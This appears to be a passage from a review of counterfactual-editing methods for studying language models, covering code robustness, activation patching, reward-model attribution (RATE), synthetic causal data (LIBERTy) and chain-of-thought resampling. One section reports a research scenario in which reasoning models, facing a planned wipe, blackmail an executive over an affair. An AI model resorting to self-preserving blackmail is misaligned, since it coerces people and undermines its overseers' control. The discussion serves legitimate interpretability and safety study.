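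The test used 40 programs containing 295 such assignments. Aditi rewrote them by reversing the order of conditions, renaming identifiers to labels such as "id_000", or adding redundant parentheses, so that "a && b" ("a and b") became "((a) && (b))". Both models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling can't explain the changes in their output.

| Model and edit | Correct before | Correct after | Lost | Gained | Share of correct answers lost |
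| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, parentheses | 206 | 173 | 45 | 12 | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, parentheses | 159 | 147 | 43 | 31 | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, renaming | 206 | 203 | 21 | 18 | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, renaming | 159 | 188 | 31 | 60 | 19.5% |

Let L be the number of correct answers lost, G the number gained, B the number correct before the edit and N the total. Then:

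- change in accuracy = (G − L)/N;
- share of correct answers lost = L/B.

Renaming corrected 60 of DeepSeek's 295 answers and made 31 of its 159 correct answers wrong (19.5%). Accuracy rose by the difference, (60 − 31)/295 or 9.8 points, which does not show that 91 answers changed between right and wrong.

Other summary scores can give opposite impressions of the same data. TF-Bench's robustness score divides accuracy after the edit by accuracy before it, which would give DeepSeek 118% and suggest that renaming helped. With the 76 answers that were wrong both times left out, the mutation effect from Hooda and colleagues would be 91/219, or 42%, which suggests that renaming did serious damage.

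If a model's answers before and after renaming were unrelated, and 63.7% were correct after renaming, it would lose about 36% of its earlier correct answers by chance. DeepSeek lost 19.5%, roughly halfway between that figure and losing none.

These estimates are imprecise because they come from only 40 programs. The 95% interval for DeepSeek's 9.8-point gain runs from −2.5 to +21.6. Aditi makes no claim about causes. Extra parentheses make the logic more explicit, but they also add tokens and make the code look unusual. In some failures, a model turned "not (a or b)" into "(not a) or (not b)", which means something different.

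### Patching activations in code models

In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to look for where in a network a misleading name has its effect, which edits to the input alone can't show. They wrote 45 sets of three short Python functions. In the first version, the function's name or comment matches the code. In the second, a small change makes the description wrong, such as "odd" instead of "even". In the third, the description stays the same but the code changes. All three versions have the same number of tokens.

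Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted what the functions return. Their accuracy was 39.7 percentage points lower on average when a function's description disagreed with its code. But the test included only pairs of description and code that misled at least one of the four models, so the drop is weak evidence of how often misleading descriptions fool models in general.

The patches replaced the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer adds to, at one token and one layer. A recovery score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it moved the model's preference all the way to that of the other version. Typical scores were:

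- 1.01 at the changed text, around layer 2;
- 0.52 at a few tokens in between, around layers 10 and 11;
- 1.00 at the last token, around layers 23 to 26.

Abdelsalam and colleagues conclude that information about the conflict enters at the changed text, passes through a few other tokens and collects at the end. The design almost guarantees the start and end of this path. If two programs differ in only one place, patching that place in an early layer is nearly the same as swapping the text. In the final layers, the last token's activations largely determine the answer. The informative result is that so few tokens in between matter, typically one per run. Their score of 0.52 is partly due to selection, since the analysis ignored anything below 0.3.

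The choice of programs had an even larger effect in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (Kumar, Maity and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines whether a small group of components, called a circuit, produces code models' preference for Python. It measures the probability that the next token begins Rust, C# or PHP syntax, minus the probability that it begins Python syntax. It then compares this value on matching prompts in Python and another language, which can differ by at most 2.

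The difference was about 1.6 on 64 pairs built from four templates, but never exceeded 0.012 on 128 pairs of real functions. The template prompts end with a label such as "# language: python", so the next token has to begin a function in that language. The real functions end at arbitrary points, where tokens that begin a function are unlikely. The larger figure mostly shows that models follow the label, and neither figure measures how strongly a model prefers Python when free to choose. On ten plain requests with no label, models leaned towards Python in 12 of 15 combinations of model and language, usually slightly.

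The conclusion also depended on how many components were searched. Kumar and colleagues ranked components by how much the preference changed when they replaced each one's activation with its average. They kept the top 12 and searched these for a small circuit that reproduced most of the effect of patching all 12. The circuit beat random groups of the same size in 1 of 15 combinations, compared with 6 of 15 when they kept the top 40. Random groups are a lenient comparison, because only the circuit comes from a search for strong effects. Keeping 40 components also gives that search more to choose from.

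Some patches had the opposite of the intended effect. In CodeLlama-7B, copying activations from a C# prompt into a Python prompt increased the model's confidence that Python should follow. Kumar and colleagues suggest that late-layer activations from C# code create a state that the network never produces after a Python label, so it defaults to its most confident prediction. All the significant results of this kind came from searches that found no small circuit and returned every candidate, including the damaging late layers. The explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from which layers did the damage, without measuring how far the patched states were from ordinary ones.

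## Rewriting a text to change one attribute

Researchers rename variables to change how a program looks without changing what it does. To test whether a model responds to a review's sentiment or a job applicant's gender, they have to change what the text conveys, but only in that respect. Such attributes usually depend on more than one token. Making a negative film review positive requires edits throughout, and each edit can also change the review's length, tone or factual claims.

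### Restaurant reviews edited by people

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers edit 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable. Each edit targeted one aspect of the restaurant (food, service, ambiance or noise), either changing what the review said about it or removing every mention of it. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" became "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". This produced 15,089 texts in total. Five workers labelled the aspects of each text and rated it from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

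The effect of an edit on a classifier's output f is f(edited review) − f(original review). People rated the same kinds of texts, so their average response can serve as a comparison. The table shows how many stars a review gained when an aspect went from negative to positive, both in people's ratings and in the output of a BERT classifier trained to predict the stars.

| Aspect | People | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
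| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT puts the aspects in the same order as people do, though it seems to react more strongly to service and ambiance.

Abraham and colleagues built the collection mainly to test explanation methods. Each method had to predict how an edit would change the classifier's output, without seeing the edited review. They compared six methods with a simple baseline, which looks for another real review with the same aspects as the edited one. For the lobster example, any review with bad food, good decor and rude service would do. The baseline runs the classifier on this review and subtracts the output for the original.

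The baseline did best at predicting the direction and size of the effects. Only two methods equalled it on any measure. One of them, INLP, which removes information about an aspect from the network's internal state, matched the baseline on direction.

The comparison somewhat favored the baseline, which was given both predicted labels for all the aspects and the change to make, while several of the other methods were given neither. Still, the other methods couldn't beat it even though a borrowed review differs from the original in cuisine, length and style. One advantage of the baseline is that it runs the actual classifier on text that a customer wrote.

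### Rewriting a text twice

Human edits are expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to rewrite texts. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) do this in *RATE* to study reward models, which score responses to a prompt. Developers train language models to produce responses that score highly, so it matters what the scores depend on.

The simplest way to estimate how sentiment affects reward is to compare the average reward of positive responses with that of negative ones. If the negative responses also have more typos, the comparison mixes the effects of sentiment and typos. Asking a language model to flip the sentiment and "change *nothing* else" keeps the topic the same, but the model often also tidies up the text. GPT-4o, the rewriter in these experiments, corrects typos even when the instructions don't mention them.

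RATE solves this by rewriting the text a second time, back to its original sentiment, and comparing the two rewrites with each other. Here is an example with invented rewards.

| Text | Sentiment | Typos | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Negative | Yes | 0 |
| First rewrite | Positive | No | 3 |
| Second rewrite | Negative | No | 1 |

RATE estimates the effect of positive sentiment by comparing the two rewrites, neither of which has typos, and gets 3 − 1 = 2 points. Comparing the first rewrite with the original would give 3 points, because that difference also includes the effect of removing the typos. Removing them raised the reward by 1 point, as the second rewrite shows, since it has the same sentiment as the original but scores 1 point higher.

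For a text that starts positive, the first rewrite is negative and the second is positive, so RATE subtracts the first rewrite's reward from the second's. Averaging the differences over all the texts gives the average effect of the attribute. Reber and colleagues also average separately over texts that started with the attribute and texts that started without it, because the two effects can differ.

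In one real conversation, the original response apologised and asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". The rewriter, told to make this response positive, instead explained what the Task Rabbit service does. A second rewrite made the explanation less positive but didn't go back to asking a question. The original received a reward of 0.077, the first rewrite 0.108 and the second 0.094. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimate of 0.031 for the effect of sentiment on the reward. RATE compares the two rewrites and gives 0.014, which is lower because most of the first rewrite's gain came from answering the question.

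### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. They divide a text's properties into the target attribute, properties that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and properties that it may change (such as typos).

1. The changeable properties of a rewrite come from the same distribution whichever way the rewriter flips the attribute.
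2. The reward is a sum of two parts, A + B, where A depends on the target attribute and the fixed properties, and B depends on the changeable ones.

The proof is short. The difference between the positive and the negative rewrite is:

A(positive, topic) − A(negative, topic) + B(positive rewrite) − B(negative rewrite).

Under the first assumption, the two B terms are equal on average, so they cancel. Under the second, the remaining difference in A equals what the original text would gain if its sentiment changed and everything else, including its typos, stayed the same.

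The first assumption fails if the side effects depend on the direction of the rewrite. This probably happens in one of the published examples. The original response listed what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do for a student. The negative rewrite changed this to "is unable to", and the positive second rewrite changed it back. The three texts received rewards of 0.107, 0.039 and 0.109, in that order. RATE estimates the effect of sentiment as 0.070, close to the 0.068 from a single rewrite. But the negative version is probably also wrong about the degree, and a reward model should give it a lower score for that. Rewriting twice can't separate the two effects because the error appears and disappears together with the negative sentiment.

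The formal version of this assumption also requires the rewriter to produce the same mix of side effects whatever text it starts from. Suppose that, in the invented example, the rewriter fixes only half of the remaining typos each time, and that typos lower the score in proportion to their number. The first rewrite then scores 2.5 and the second 0.75. RATE gives 1.75, which is below the correct value of 2 but closer to it than the 2.5 from a single rewrite.

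The second assumption fails if the properties interact. A reward model might give 2 extra points for positive sentiment in clean text but only 1 in text full of typos. RATE would report 2, the correct effect for clean text, although making the original text positive and keeping its typos would add only 1 point.

### Testing RATE on known effects

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a case where they could predict the right answer. They added typos to film reviews, but only those that began with a vowel, then estimated how much an initial vowel changes a reward model's score. The true effect should be close to zero. As they added more typos, the simple comparison of averages and the single rewrite both gave increasingly negative estimates, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

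One of these reviews contained typos and received a reward of −7.6. Both rewrites were free of typos and scored −5.6. Comparing the original with a single rewrite therefore attributes a 2-point loss to the initial vowel, while comparing the two rewrites, as RATE does, shows no effect.

This is a favourable test, because GPT-4o fixes typos almost every time it rewrites a text, in either direction, as the first assumption requires. The test shows that the correction works when the side effects are consistent, but not how often they are consistent.

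A second test treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and estimated the effect of length, which should also be near zero. The researchers selected film reviews so that positive ones were increasingly likely to be long, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The estimate from the simple comparison changed greatly as they did this. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, while the RATE estimate remained stable. In a third test, they estimated the effect of helpfulness while making helpful responses more likely to be complex. Both rewriting methods gave fairly steady estimates, and RATE's were steadier.

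On widely used reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. One reward model, from the company NCSOFT, was designed to correct several biases of an earlier model, including a preference for long responses. The RATE estimates suggest that it reduced this preference less than it seemed to, partly because the earlier model's preference may have been overestimated, and that it may have started to penalise complexity.

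### Comparing with an ordinary rewording

Researchers can measure how much rewording alone changes the output instead of trying to cancel side effects. Yang and colleagues found that gender swaps and paraphrases changed answers to medical exam questions at similar rates, and they developed this comparison into a statistical test. For each edit, they generate a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens, because larger paraphrases have larger effects. A small Llama model changed its answer to one medical question in 6% of cases when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, and in 14% of cases when they changed 60%.

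They used the test to check an earlier study's finding that models' medical advice depended on a patient's gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests found an effect larger than that of paraphrasing. All five involved adding colourful language, and none involved gender. With just 100 patient descriptions, though, the tests could easily have missed a small effect.

In a larger experiment, Yang and colleagues did find an effect of gender. They asked Qwen3-32B whether people in 4,472 short biographies were professors or nurses. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a biography to describe a woman consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by about 0.6. The model was usually so confident that a shift of this size didn't change its answer.

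A paraphrase baseline can show that an edit has a larger effect than ordinary rewording, but not which property of the edit is responsible. In the criminal-justice example, an accurate paraphrase would hardly change the reward, so the edit would have a large effect by comparison, and a researcher might still wrongly attribute all of it to sentiment.

### A causal model that produces the text

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, take a different approach to the whole problem. They write down a causal model of how a text comes about and use it to generate both the original and the changed version. The model contains concepts, such as an applicant's age and education, and an equation for each concept. In the CV data, education has four levels, from high school (0) to a doctorate (3):

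education = round[0.4 × (race + age group + gender) + noise], kept between 0 and 3.

The inputs are numerical codes, such as 0 for women and 1 for men. The noise is a random number that stands for everything else that affects a person's education. The equations are loosely based on statistics about American workers, but Toker and colleagues don't present them as a true account of society.

Once the equations have set the value of every concept, GPT-4o writes the text from those values, a template that sets out the structure, and a persona with some personal details. The template and persona make the texts more varied. GPT-4o always chooses its most likely next token, so the same inputs should produce the same text.

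To create a counterfactual text, the procedure follows three steps that Pearl laid out:

1. Keep the noise values, template and persona of the original.
2. Set one concept to a new value.
3. Recalculate every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

A woman whose race and age group both have code 1 and whose noise value is 0.5 has an education value of 0.4 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.3, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Changing her gender to male raises the value to 0.4 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.7, which rounds to 2, so the new CV describes a man with a master's degree. The change in education can then affect work experience, certificates and other concepts.

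There are three datasets, with texts of a little over 300 words on average.

| Dataset | Text | What the model predicts | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workplace violence | A nurse's interview with a personnel officer | No violence, verbal violence or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | A post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | A personal statement for a job application | How strongly to recommend the applicant | 998 |

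In the first and last datasets, the concepts determine the label. In the second, the disease determines the symptoms, so changing a symptom changes the text but not the disease.

### Which explanations predict the effects

Like Abraham and colleagues, Toker and colleagues use their pairs to test explanation methods. They measure how far each predicted effect is from the real one, and add a measure called order-faithfulness, which checks whether a method ranks effects correctly. Suppose changing a CV's education raises the probability of a recommendation by 0.30, and changing the gender raises it by 0.05. An explanation that scores education 8 and gender 2 ranks them correctly, even though its scores aren't probabilities. Order-faithfulness is the share of such comparisons that a method gets right, taken separately for each possible label.

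The table gives averages over five models. Three were trained on the generated texts, and the other two, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, received only instructions. "Matching" means finding other texts in the dataset that have the new value of the concept but otherwise resemble the original.

| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching with a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
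| Matching on the probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on the most likely value of each concept | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with an untrained-for-the-task language model | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing a concept from the internal state (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method measures similarity with a version of the language model DeBERTa trained to predict the same label. This gives it an advantage when the model under study is also a trained DeBERTa, because the two models are nearly identical. Its error is 0.16 in that case, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o.

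The poor result for rewriting is more surprising, because rewriting by a language model beat matching in earlier work on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest that rewriting did well there because language models are good at imitating human edits, which served as the correct answers. In LIBERTy, the correct answer depends on equations that Gemini is not given, whereas matching uses texts produced by those equations.

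Gemini's scores also depended on its instructions. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the CV data with the three trained models. Telling Gemini to change one concept and leave everything else alone gave the lowest order-faithfulness, 0.49. Telling it that causally linked concepts might need adjusting gave the highest, 0.58. (Toker and colleagues name a different prompt as the best and use it in their main results, but by their own figures it came third of the four on both measures.) This ranking makes sense, since a LIBERTy counterfactual does change the linked concepts. But this can't fully explain Gemini's low scores, because the two methods that match on concepts also try to keep the other concepts the same, and they did much better.

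### Direct and total effects

RATE and LIBERTy define the effect of an attribute differently. RATE tries to hold everything else in the text fixed, which gives the direct effect. LIBERTy lets the other concepts change as its equations dictate, which gives the total effect. In the example of the woman with a bachelor's degree:

- direct effect = f(man, bachelor's) − f(woman, bachelor's);
- total effect = f(man, master's) − f(woman, bachelor's).

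The two can disagree completely. Here are three imaginary programs that score CVs, each of which adds 0.2 points per level of education.

| What the program does with gender | Direct effect | Total effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds 0.1 for men | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Ignores it | 0 | 0.2 |
| Subtracts 0.2 for men | −0.2 | 0 |

Gender has a total effect on the second program's scores, although the program never uses gender. The third program penalises men, but gender has no total effect on its scores. The direct effect shows whether a program treats equally qualified men and women alike. The total effect is how much an applicant's score would have differed if they had been born a man and their life had followed the equations, so the estimate is only as accurate as the equations.

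The same edit can therefore be valid for one purpose and invalid for the other. Under RATE, adding a master's degree is an off-target change, while under LIBERTy, keeping the bachelor's degree is an error. A second rewrite doesn't solve the problem for RATE if the rewriter gives the man a master's degree and then gives the woman her bachelor's degree back, because the two rewrites still differ in degree as well as gender.

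Other researchers also have to choose between measuring an attribute's total effect, which includes its effects on other features, and its direct effect, and they don't always make the choice clearly. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, create pairs of responses to train reward models. Their definition of the ideal counterfactual includes an attribute's effects on other features, which describes a total effect. But they ask a language model for rewrites that change the other attributes as little as possible, which is closer to a direct effect. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) is explicit about measuring total effects. In one version of its method, a language model changes a sensitive attribute in a health record and updates any feature with a plausible causal link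 to it. The model gets no causal rules, so the measured effect depends on which features it treats as linked.

In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) reject a rewrite if more than one or two concepts besides the target have changed. They allow this margin because concepts are naturally correlated. The check covers only the concepts on their list. In their example, "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" becomes "I feel a strong headache since this morning". The rewrite removes the sensitivity to light, but it also adds when the headache started, which could matter for a diagnosis.

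### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

Toker and colleagues also used their pairs to measure how sensitive the models are, by adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the three labels. A model that switches completely from one label to another scores 2. They report that the two models that received only instructions, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, were less sensitive to demographic concepts, and suggest that developers had trained them to be. The table shows some of their results, with the effect on the true label in the last column.

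| Concept | Qwen2.5 (trained on the data) | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | True label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race (violence) | 0.691 | 0.224 | 0.724 | 0.484 |
| Gender (violence) | 1.314 | 0.227 | 0.594 | 1.271 |
| Age (violence) | 1.045 | 0.226 | 0.300 | 1.154 |
| Hospital department (violence) | 1.308 | 0.227 | 1.203 | 1.232 |
| Race (CV) | 0.522 | 0.374 | 0.417 | 0.636 |
| Gender (CV) | 0.361 | 0.283 | 0.208 | 0.369 |
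| Education (CV) | 0.799 | 0.437 | 0.679 | 1.357 |
| Certificates (CV) | 0.425 | 0.329 | 0.227 | 0.599 |

These figures only weakly support the suggestion. In the violence data, Llama was about equally insensitive to everything, including the nurse's department, so its low scores for race and gender need no special explanation. GPT-4o was more sensitive to race in that dataset than any of the trained models. In the CV data, GPT-4o responded about as little to certificates as to gender, and there is no obvious reason to train a model to ignore certificates. The trained models had also learned from examples in which these concepts affected the label, while Llama and GPT-4o had not, so we would expect a gap anyway.

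The scores also measure total effects. In the equations for the CV data, gender affects the label for how good an applicant is only through education and what follows from it. The true effect of 0.369 is therefore entirely indirect, and GPT-4o's 0.208 could come from a different degree in the text.

Part of the score could also come from different wording. Because the measure adds up absolute changes, random changes in either direction raise the score instead of cancelling out. A comparison with paraphrases of the same texts would show how much of a score of 0.2 remains after accounting for ordinary rewording. Researchers could test the suggestion about training by comparing Llama with an earlier version that hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

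### Texts written by a model

Even with the persona and template held fixed, GPT-4o changes more than it has to. In one published pair, the only intended change is the applicant's socioeconomic status, from low to medium, but the new CV also mentions leading teams and increasing client engagement. In another, the nurse's gender and department change while the type of licence stays the same, but only the original nurse first trained for a higher licence.

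These aren't errors by LIBERTy's definition, because GPT-4o is part of the causal model. Whatever it writes after the change is the correct counterfactual, so the measured effect is exact. But a recruiter who learned that a program had raised an applicant's score because of "socioeconomic status" would want to know that the second CV also claimed leadership experience. The effect is exact for CVs written by GPT-4o, but it could differ if another model wrote them.

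Thirteen graduates checked samples of the texts and rated their fluency 4.85 out of 5. They also rated pairs of texts on how plausibly the same person could have written the second if the concept had been different, giving an average of 4.44. They could find or infer 94.2% of the concept values overall, but only 84.7% in the CVs. If a CV never conveys one of its concepts, changing that concept tests little more than the effect of rewording.

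Fluent text can still differ from real job applications. One of the CVs contains the sentence "My medium socioeconomic background has instilled in me a strong work ethic", which few applicants would write. Toker and colleagues reply that language models now write a growing share of real documents, so synthetic inputs are becoming ordinary. They also point out that an explanation method only has to describe the model correctly, whether or not the data are realistic.

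Both replies are reasonable for comparing explanation methods. For the three trained models, the generated texts are on-distribution in the strictest sense, since each model learned its task from 1,500 of them. The results for GPT-4o are harder to generalize. Its sensitivity to race in these interviews, where nurses state their race because the interviewer asks, may be a poor guide to how it would treat a real CV that only hints at race.

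RATE's rewrites have a similar drawback, since rewriting a text twice doesn't restore it. When Reber and colleagues did this to responses from real conversations, the sentiment returned to where it started, but the distribution of rewards shifted. Their estimates therefore describe how a reward model scores text in GPT-4o's style. This is probably an advantage for a reward model, because it usually scores text from language models, and a film review full of typos is a less typical input. It would be a disadvantage for a program that sorts handwritten complaints from customers.

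## Replacing one sentence in a model's written reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Researchers can stop the model partway, replace the sentence it just wrote with a different one, and let it continue. The natural comparison for the new sentence is the text that the model itself would have written at that point.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that edits which ignore this standard give misleading results. They call new text on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it after the preceding text, and off-policy if not. (In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its next action.) On-policy text is on-distribution in a narrow sense. A sentence typical of the model can still be off-policy if it comes from a different chain of thought.

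### A scenario that invites blackmail

In their main test case, a model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. At 4:53 pm, Alex reads emails showing that Kyle Johnson, the technology chief, is going to wipe Alex at 5 pm and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair.

Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models. For each sentence, they discarded it and everything after it, then had the model write 100 new continuations. Another model sorted the final responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

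The counterfactual importance of a sentence is Σ q(c) × log(q(c)/p(c)), where p(c) is the share of responses in category c when the sentence is present, and q(c) is the share when the model has written something with a different meaning in its place. Sridhar and colleagues used the same measure to compare predictions for masked and ordinary inputs. If the only categories are blackmail and no blackmail, and replacing the sentence lowers the blackmail share from 60% to 57%, the score is about 0.002.

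This score can miss an idea that matters, because a reasoning model often repeats itself. If the researcher removes "I could use the affair as leverage", the model may write much the same thing two sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure resilience, which is how often a removed idea has to be removed again:

1. Resample the chain of thought from the target sentence onwards.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the target.
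3. If it is close enough, add one to the score and resample again from that sentence.
4. Stop when no close match appears.

They then recalculate importance using only continuations in which the idea never comes back, and call the result counterfactual++ importance.

### Statements about survival

Self-preservation sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, and sentences that set out a plan scored higher. Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements are more like rationalisations than causes of the blackmail.

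The high score for plans comes partly from how the measure is built. If a continuation never again mentions anything like "threaten Kyle with exposure", the model very likely doesn't blackmail anybody in it. Keeping only those continuations is closer to observing that the plan is absent than to making it absent, and the two can give different answers, as with cholesterol and heart disease.

The low score for survival statements is more convincing. The same selection could have inflated it if talk of survival usually went along with blackmail, but it stayed close to zero. Inserting such statements elsewhere also changed the blackmail rate very little.

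However, this result is only about the model's written sentences. The prompt already includes the planned wipe and an instruction to consider what the situation implies for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. A concern for survival could therefore shape the whole chain of thought without being written down, and deleting a sentence wouldn't remove it. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect internal representations, and they describe the result as a null finding. Rewriting the emails so that nobody plans to wipe Alex would test the motive more directly.

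### Four sources for a new sentence

Macar and colleagues next tried to talk the models out of blackmail. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, proposed an alternative, mentioned consequences, called for a pause or questioned the current approach. The sentences came from four sources:

- the researchers, who wrote them by hand;
- other models' chains of thought;
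- the same model's chains of thought from other runs;
- resampling, in which the model wrote a batch of candidates for that exact position and the researchers kept those with the intended meaning.

Only the resampled sentences count as on-policy. They had larger and more consistent effects on the final decision than the other three kinds, reducing blackmail by up to 100% for some targets. The effects of the other three kinds clustered near zero.

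The paper also reports how the model responded immediately after each insertion, judged from the 128 characters on either side. The model could ignore the inserted sentence, acknowledge it but keep its plan, or change its plan.

| Source | No effect (blackmail) | Acknowledged (blackmail) | Plan changed (blackmail) | Plan changed (whistleblowing) | Plan changed (maths) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
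| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 70.5% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 77.8% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 87.4% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail case, handwritten sentences changed the plan slightly less often than resampled ones, by 2.7 percentage points. Models ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often, but most of that difference was offset because they more often acknowledged resampled sentences without changing the plan. In the maths problems, handwritten sentences changed the plan more often than resampled ones, although resampling scored higher on a separate 0-to-5 rating of the average effect, 3.84 to 3.49.

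Off-policy sentences usually did redirect the next few lines, so their weak effect on the final decision must have another cause. The models may have returned to the old plan later, or the new plan may have been no better, since the categories don't record which way a plan changed. The two changes below both count as plan changes, but only the second leads away from using the affair. In one published example, the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?" shifted the reasoning from Kyle's passcode to telling his colleagues about the affair. In a resampled example, "However, that's speculative" shifted it to the possibility of writing to the board about the business risks of losing Alex.

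### What else a resampled sentence changes

A model computes its continuation from the preceding text and has no other record of where a sentence came from. If a researcher wrote the same sentence the model would have produced, in the same place, its effect would be identical. Any difference in effect between the four sources must therefore come from what the sentences said and where they were inserted.

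"Actually, I'm not sure about this", one of the handwritten sentences, could go almost anywhere. "However, that's speculative" also expresses doubt, but it refers to the idea just before it, that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. Researchers who select candidate sentences that express doubt get this extra content too, and it is an off-target change if the claim is about the effect of doubt in general.

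Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, show how much such content can matter. They had small Qwen models solve maths problems and estimated the value of each step by running 50 continuations from before it and 50 from after it. In one geometry problem, the model wrote "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup". This did not change its chance of reaching its eventual answer. Later it wrote "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". That step uncovered a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Both sentences are on-policy and express doubt, so a filter based on similar meaning might well treat them as interchangeable.

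Two comparisons by Macar and colleagues also suggest that fit with the context matters more than authorship. Sentences the same model wrote in other runs did no better than handwritten ones, so matching the model's style isn't enough. Sentences that an AI agent constructed using the model's token probabilities were still less effective than resampled ones, so being likely doesn't seem to be enough either.

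The choice of positions could also favour resampling. The main experiment used the five positions in each chain with the highest counterfactual importance, where, by definition, a resampled sentence tends to change the outcome. Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern at random positions, so this can't be the whole explanation. Some bias might remain, because resampling may yield no suitable candidate at positions where the model rarely produces an ethical objection. The on-policy results would then come mainly from positions where the model already produced such objections some of the time.

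A better control would be handwritten sentences that are as specific as the resampled ones, such as "Threatening Kyle could backfire, so I should write to the board instead". If these worked equally well, the advantage of resampling would be that it finds relevant sentences, not that the model wrote them.

The results for handwritten sentences are the relevant ones for a developer who wants to steer a model by inserting a stock warning, and they are discouraging. But they are poor evidence that doubt has no effect when the model produces it on its own.

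### Whether models detect foreign text

In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues suggest that off-policy text triggers error correction because the model treats the sentence as "not me" or "not relevant". Later experiments favour the second explanation, at least for open models.

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, edited half of the chains of thought in each test and asked four open reasoning models whether theirs had been changed. When warned of possible edits, the models usually did only slightly better than chance, even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. Without the warning, they performed at chance. They were about as good at spotting edits to another model's reasoning as to their own, which counts against the idea that they detect edits by recognizing that the text isn't theirs.

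Irrelevant text was easier to detect. On questions from a general-knowledge benchmark, models that knew a step had been inserted located it in 42.5 to 89.5% of cases if it had nothing to do with the problem. They located paraphrased or deleted steps in only a low single-digit percentage of cases. When the inserted step was on topic but didn't follow from the rest, detection was well below chance. Generic expressions of doubt are closer to this last kind, so models probably don't recognise most of them as insertions.

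Some commercial models do better. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models for harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and then inserted reasoning that argued for the option the model normally rejects. Claude Opus 4.5 later identified about 35% of these passages as foreign and never made that accusation against its own text. In 48.6% of cases it moved back towards its usual preference. (The inserted reasoning appeared in the visible answer, because the model's interface doesn't allow edits to its hidden reasoning.)

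Detecting the text was almost unrelated to resisting it, with a correlation of 0.08 across models and conditions. Rewriting the passage in another model's style made Anthropic's models much more likely to flag it but had little consistent effect on resistance, which depended mainly on whether the passage opposed the model's preference. A model can therefore return to its earlier line of reasoning without identifying any text as foreign. When Wang and colleagues only asked models to continue an altered conversation, almost none mentioned the alteration.

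A model's reports are also an incomplete measure of how it responds. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. Each of five chat models had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading the other four models' answers.

Context also affected how certain Llama-3.1-70B was about the text that followed. The model begins its answer to "Describe haggis" with "Haggis is". When Asvin G. and Lindsey put this opening after the request "Think of a food" instead, the model was less certain over the next few hundred tokens, even though the words were its own. The same happened with all eight pairs of requests they tried. They found that this effect and the model's explicit reports of inserted text rely on different internal mechanisms.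 The near-chance reports in Napa and colleagues' tests therefore don't rule out that the models responded in ways they didn't report.

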